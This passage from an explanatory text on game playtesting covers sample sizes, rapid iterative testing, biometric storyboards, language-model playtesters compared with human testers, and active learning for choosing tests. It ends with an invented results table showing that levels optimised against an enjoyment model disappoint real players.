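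Tests of balance need large samples too. *RuleSmith* (2026) used a search to adjust the rules of a small strategy game until two sides, both played by language models, won about equally often. The researchers checked the result in separate runs of 200 and 300 games between language models. Their tests with people were small and gave only preliminary evidence. If people played 60 games and each side won 30, the 95% interval for either side's true win rate would run from about 38% to 62%, so the rules could be fair or could let one side win three times in five. With 300 games split evenly, the interval would narrow to between 44% and 56%.

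### What playtests find that a score leaves out

The studio can learn from a reported share of 41% that players dislike its levels, but not what to change. It can often find that out by watching people play. *Using the RITE method to improve products* (Medlock, Wixon and colleagues, 2002) describes tests of the tutorial for the strategy game *Age of Empires II*. Players were told to chop wood, but there were no trees on the screen, and the first player spent a long time confused. After the team put trees in view and taught players how to explore for more, none of the next 15 players had the problem.

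Thinking aloud, in which players say what they are thinking as they play, helps to explain behaviour that looks odd. When the tutorial instructed players to "Train 5 Swordsmen", they walked their villagers to the barracks because they believed villagers could become swordsmen. In the game, the barracks produces swordsmen from food and gold. The team learned from this mistaken belief that the wording was at fault, whereas a log would have recorded only a failure to produce units.

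In what Medlock and colleagues call rapid iterative testing and evaluation, a team repairs a fault as soon as its cause is clear, then tests the repair on the next player. One team used this method on a game tutorial. Six of eight players had made the same mistake, and the game used both "train units" and "create units", so the team changed the wording to "train" everywhere. The next player still made the mistake. The team then switched to "create", and the problem did not return in seven more sessions. Over 16 players and six revisions, the team found 31 problems and fixed 30, and six of its 36 fixes were second attempts. Errors sometimes rose after a revision because players could now reach parts of the tutorial that an earlier fault had blocked.

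Small samples suit this work because the faults are common. If a problem affects a share p of players, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. After the last revision, six players showed none of the repaired problems. Medlock and colleagues conclude that the repairs were at least 88% likely to have worked for problems that affect 30% of players, and at least 47% likely for those that affect 10%. Strictly, these are the chances that an unrepaired problem would have reappeared. Six sessions will therefore usually reveal a common problem but often miss a rare one, and they are too few to show that a level has become 5% more fun.

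Interviews and open questions can explain why a player's ratings seem to conflict. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026), people played a game whose characters ran on a language model. They rated the collaboration tasks as the least suited to free conversation, yet most often chose them as the part they would replay. Their written explanations suggest that the tasks were mentally demanding but fun enough to be worth the effort. A designer who saw only the suitability ratings might have cut these tasks.

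Players' explanations can also suggest what to vary next. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of computer-controlled opponents, and nine judged the same kind to be the most human-like. They mentioned that it adapted to their behaviour and picked up health when it was running low. People are often wrong about the causes of their preferences, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were about the stockings, so a studio should treat such comments as hypotheses to test.

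Bodily signals help locate moments that players forget to mention. Mirza-Babaei (2014), in *Biometric storyboards*, developed charts that line up the events of a game with the player's comments and changes in the player's body. He intended the charts to supplement interviews and other methods.

*How Does It Play Better?* (Mirza-Babaei, Nacke and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the few controlled comparisons of games revised with and without user tests. Designers who had biometric storyboards produced games with significantly better visuals, more fun and higher gameplay quality than designers who had no user tests. Designers who had ordinary user tests gained no significant advantage over that same group. This is evidence that the storyboards helped, but weaker evidence that they helped more than ordinary tests, because one method can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss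 it even when the two work about equally well.

### Whether simulated playtesters find the same things

Software agents can already do part of this work. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, GPT-5.5 played 200 browser games and judged whether each one behaved as specified. It agreed with human testers on 87.9% of these judgements, and the testers agreed with each other on 91.4%. However, this agreement only concerns whether the games work, because the experts who wrote the specifications had to leave out anything that players could not directly observe. They could write "the spawn rate increases each wave" but not "the difficulty curve feels right".

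*GameAnything* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between an automatic evaluator and two human annotators across 40 games. The annotators used the same scoring guides and gameplay evidence as the automatic evaluator, which makes agreement more likely than if they had played for pleasure and given their own opinions. Language models are also suited to usability inspection, in which experts look for known kinds of interface fault. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) found that GPT-4 did better than the average human evaluator on two common types of app, and could do better than five evaluators combined.

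*GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* replaced the simulated playtester with people for 50 of the games. Games revised from people's reports scored higher in every round than those revised from the simulated playtester's. The difference was clearest in the later rounds, when people kept finding subtle interaction faults that the simulated playtester missed. GPT-5.5 scored the games by checking them against the specifications, so it is unknown which versions people would have enjoyed more.

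Simulated players are less reliable at predicting feelings and choices. In preliminary results from *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), real and simulated players shared some reactions, such as suspecting unfairness when an opponent had "inhuman speed", but the real players' emotional reactions were more nuanced. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tested simulated respondents in experiments where people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. They were far from a robust substitute for people, even though the models' training data may have included the human results, which should have inflated their performance.

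A study with human players can still rely on a model to evaluate the results. In *Beyond Asking* (2026), 12 people each played two personalised levels without knowing which was which. One level was based on the player's answers to a questionnaire and the other on how the player had behaved in an earlier level. A language model then estimated each player's ability from the records of play, and its estimates for the behaviour-based level were above the baseline for all 12. Those levels may have brought out more skill, but the researchers would have had to ask the players to learn whether they preferred them.

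The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* recommends measuring how closely an agent resembles human players separately from how well it finds bugs, as Ariyurek and colleagues did. An agent that deliberately plays strangely may be excellent at finding bugs but useless for predicting what ordinary players will do. A studio can sensibly use agents to remove broken levels and save its human testers for judging whether the remaining levels are fun.

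### Faults that appear over many levels

Half of the sessions in *AAAWorld* lasted 73 seconds or less. Players noticed that the steering in a racing game was reversed, and 73 seconds is long enough for that, but it is too short for anyone to grow tired of the game.

Novelty can make a new design look better than it is. The warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' study lost most of their lead in engagement within a month. A game with an unusual mechanic could lose its appeal too, and a studio that tested each player only once would miss the decline.

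Levels that score well individually can be repetitive as a set. Twenty levels with a hidden shortcut above the third gap may each earn a high score, but a person who plays all twenty will be bored by the fifth. They may also notice the pattern and start looking for the shortcut instead of exploring. A developer interviewed for *Large Language Models in Game Development* (2026) described a similar problem in a learning game, where players stop learning when the language model gives incorrect responses and are "just trying to figure out how the AI thinks".

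Some problems with a story also emerge only over time. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), nine volunteer experts tested a system in which a language model runs a tabletop role-playing game. Most said that the system kept to the theme and told a coherent story, but most also said that their choices had only a slight effect. The model often misinterpreted the intentions behind their actions, so the story did not adapt over the long term. *CriticaLLM* attributes this to a conflict between keeping the plot coherent and changing it to suit the player. A rating of one scene could easily be high because the scene was coherent, without reflecting the players' lack of influence on the story.

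To find such faults, the studio can give each player ten levels in a row from one group, ask for a short report after each, and see whether enjoyment falls faster for optimised levels than for human-made ones. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) plans a similar test for two versions of a role-playing system. Each participant will play three sessions with each version, in a balanced order, and answer a short questionnaire each time. The main measure is an 11-item form of the PXI, which the researchers chose partly because it is less tiring to repeat.

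Players who drop out can hide a decline in enjoyment. Suppose 100 people start, and half rate the first level 8 and half rate it 4, so the average is 6. If half of the less satisfied players leave and everyone else gives the same rating again, the average rises to 6.7 although nobody is enjoying the game more. The studio should compare ratings over time only for players who stayed, and report how many left each group.

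### Letting the model choose the next playtest

Players' time is the scarcest resource in all of this, so it matters which levels they play. In active learning, a program picks the next item to test according to how much the answer is likely to help. One common rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted value:

priority = predicted enjoyment + k × uncertainty

With k = 1, a level with a predicted enjoyment of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.20 has a priority of 0.80, so it is tested before a level with a prediction of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.05, whose priority is 0.75. Early tests therefore tend to explore unfamiliar levels, and later tests refine the promising ones. The rule also gives high priority to the levels that the model overestimates most. The corridor with four hundred coins, for example, has a very high predicted score, so someone will soon play it and report that it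 is dull.

Zook, Fruchter and Riedl (2014), in *Automatic Playtesting for Game Parameter Tuning via Active Learning*, tried several such rules on a shoot-'em-up. They varied the size, speed and frequency of enemy bullets, looking for settings at which players would be hit exactly six times in each wave of enemies. They had records of 991 waves from 138 players. For each rule, they started with 30 random waves, used the rule to choose which recorded wave to add next, and measured the squared error of the model's predictions on waves they had set aside.

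| How the program chose waves | Error with about 65 waves | Error with about 280 waves |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 268 | 239 |
| By expected improvement over the best so far | 210 | 242 |
| By predicted value plus uncertainty | 203 | 224 |

Adding the uncertainty bonus produced a better model from 65 waves than random choice did from 280. The advantage was largest when there was little data, and expected improvement no longer had one by 280 waves.

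In a second experiment, players compared settings for how fast their ship accelerated and how quickly it stopped, which is closer to the studio's problem because the data are opinions. There were 416 comparisons from 47 players, and predictions were measured with the F1 score, for which 1 is perfect. With 100 comparisons, the best rule for selecting them reached 0.763 for one type of model, while random selection reached 0.720 with 100 and 0.773 with 200. Careful selection therefore nearly halved the number of comparisons needed.

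These savings may not carry over fully to live tests. The program chose from playtests that people had already completed, so it could not try settings outside the recorded data. Zook and colleagues also compared many rules, and none was best throughout, so a studio would have to pick one without knowing which suits its game. They left out the 10 players who had not answered every comparison with "better" or "worse", which made the remaining answers cleaner than those a studio would collect.

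Answers collected this way are useful for training, but they give a biased estimate of the gap between predicted and reported fun, because the program chose the levels for their scores or their uncertainty. For the final test, the studio needs a separate set of levels, drawn at random from those produced at each search strength.

### What a playtest can get wrong

Testers are often polite to a game's makers, especially when the makers are in the room. This does little harm when testers are comparing versions, unless they can guess which version the makers are proud of or remember suggesting the changes themselves.

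Volunteers also differ from customers. Zook and colleagues recruited unpaid players through websites and mailing lists and analysed only those who played at least ten waves, which excludes most of the people who disliked the game at once. People who already know a game well can be unusual testers too. According to Game Developer, a designer of *Age of Empires* recalled that Microsoft once forbade employees to play the game in case they lost their objectivity. He also recommended testers with varied tastes. This matters for a model of average enjoyment because testing only people with similar tastes can't reveal that half the public would hate a level.

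A larger or more varied sample does not fix errors in players' reports. If players overrate levels with strong endings, the model and the new testers will share the error, and the gap between the model's predictions and the testers' ratings can be zero even if the levels are dull until the last ten seconds. To detect this error, the studio needs another kind of measure, such as a continuous trace of enjoyment or a record of whether players keep going when they are free to stop halfway. These measures have faults too, but probably not the same ones as the reports.

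### Reading a table of results

Suppose the studio runs the full test and gets these invented results. The second and third columns give the predicted and actual shares of players who chose each kind of level over a random one. The last column comes from different players, who played ten levels of one kind in a row.

| Levels | Predicted share | Reported share | Wanted another level after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
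| Random | – | – | 50% |
| Best of 10 | 66% | 61% | 58% |
| Best of 100 | 75% | 64% | 41% |
| Best of 1,000 | 82% | 57% | 35% |
| Long evolutionary search | 93% | 41% | 22% |
| Human-made | 70% | 69% | 63% |

Each reported share comes from 200 decisive answers by different people, so its margin of error is about 7 points. Each figure in the last column comes from 100 people and has a margin of about 10 points.

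The model's prediction for the human-made levels was almost exact, so it works on levels it was not used to select. For the levels it was used to select, the gap between the predicted and actual shares grows from 5 points to 11, 25 and 52. The evolved levels have the highest predicted share, yet players liked them less than random ones, and the interval of 34% to 48% excludes an even split. They are also 23 points below the best of 100, with a margin of error of about 10, so the decline is too large to be chance. It is less clear where the decline starts, because the 7-point drop from the best of 100 to the best of 1,000 is within the margin of error.

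Players judged the best-of-10 and best-of-100 levels about equally good when they considered them one at a time. After ten in a row, 58% of players wanted another best-of-10 level and only 41% wanted another best-of-100 level. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence if the studio planned this comparison and weaker if it noticed the difference afterwards. Choosing from 100 candidates instead of 10 has probably produced levels that are too alike.

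The studio should stop the evolutionary search and retrain the model. It should add players' answers about the evolved and best-of-1,000 levels to the training data, make the generator avoid levels that resemble each other, and repeat the test with new players. In the meantime it can release the best-of-10 levels, but it should compare them directly with the human-made ones before using them as replacements. If the reported share had still been rising at the strongest search, the studio could have continued despite the gap. If the retrained model's levels do no better than the current best of 10, the studio should stop optimising against the model and use its playtests to improve the human-made levels.
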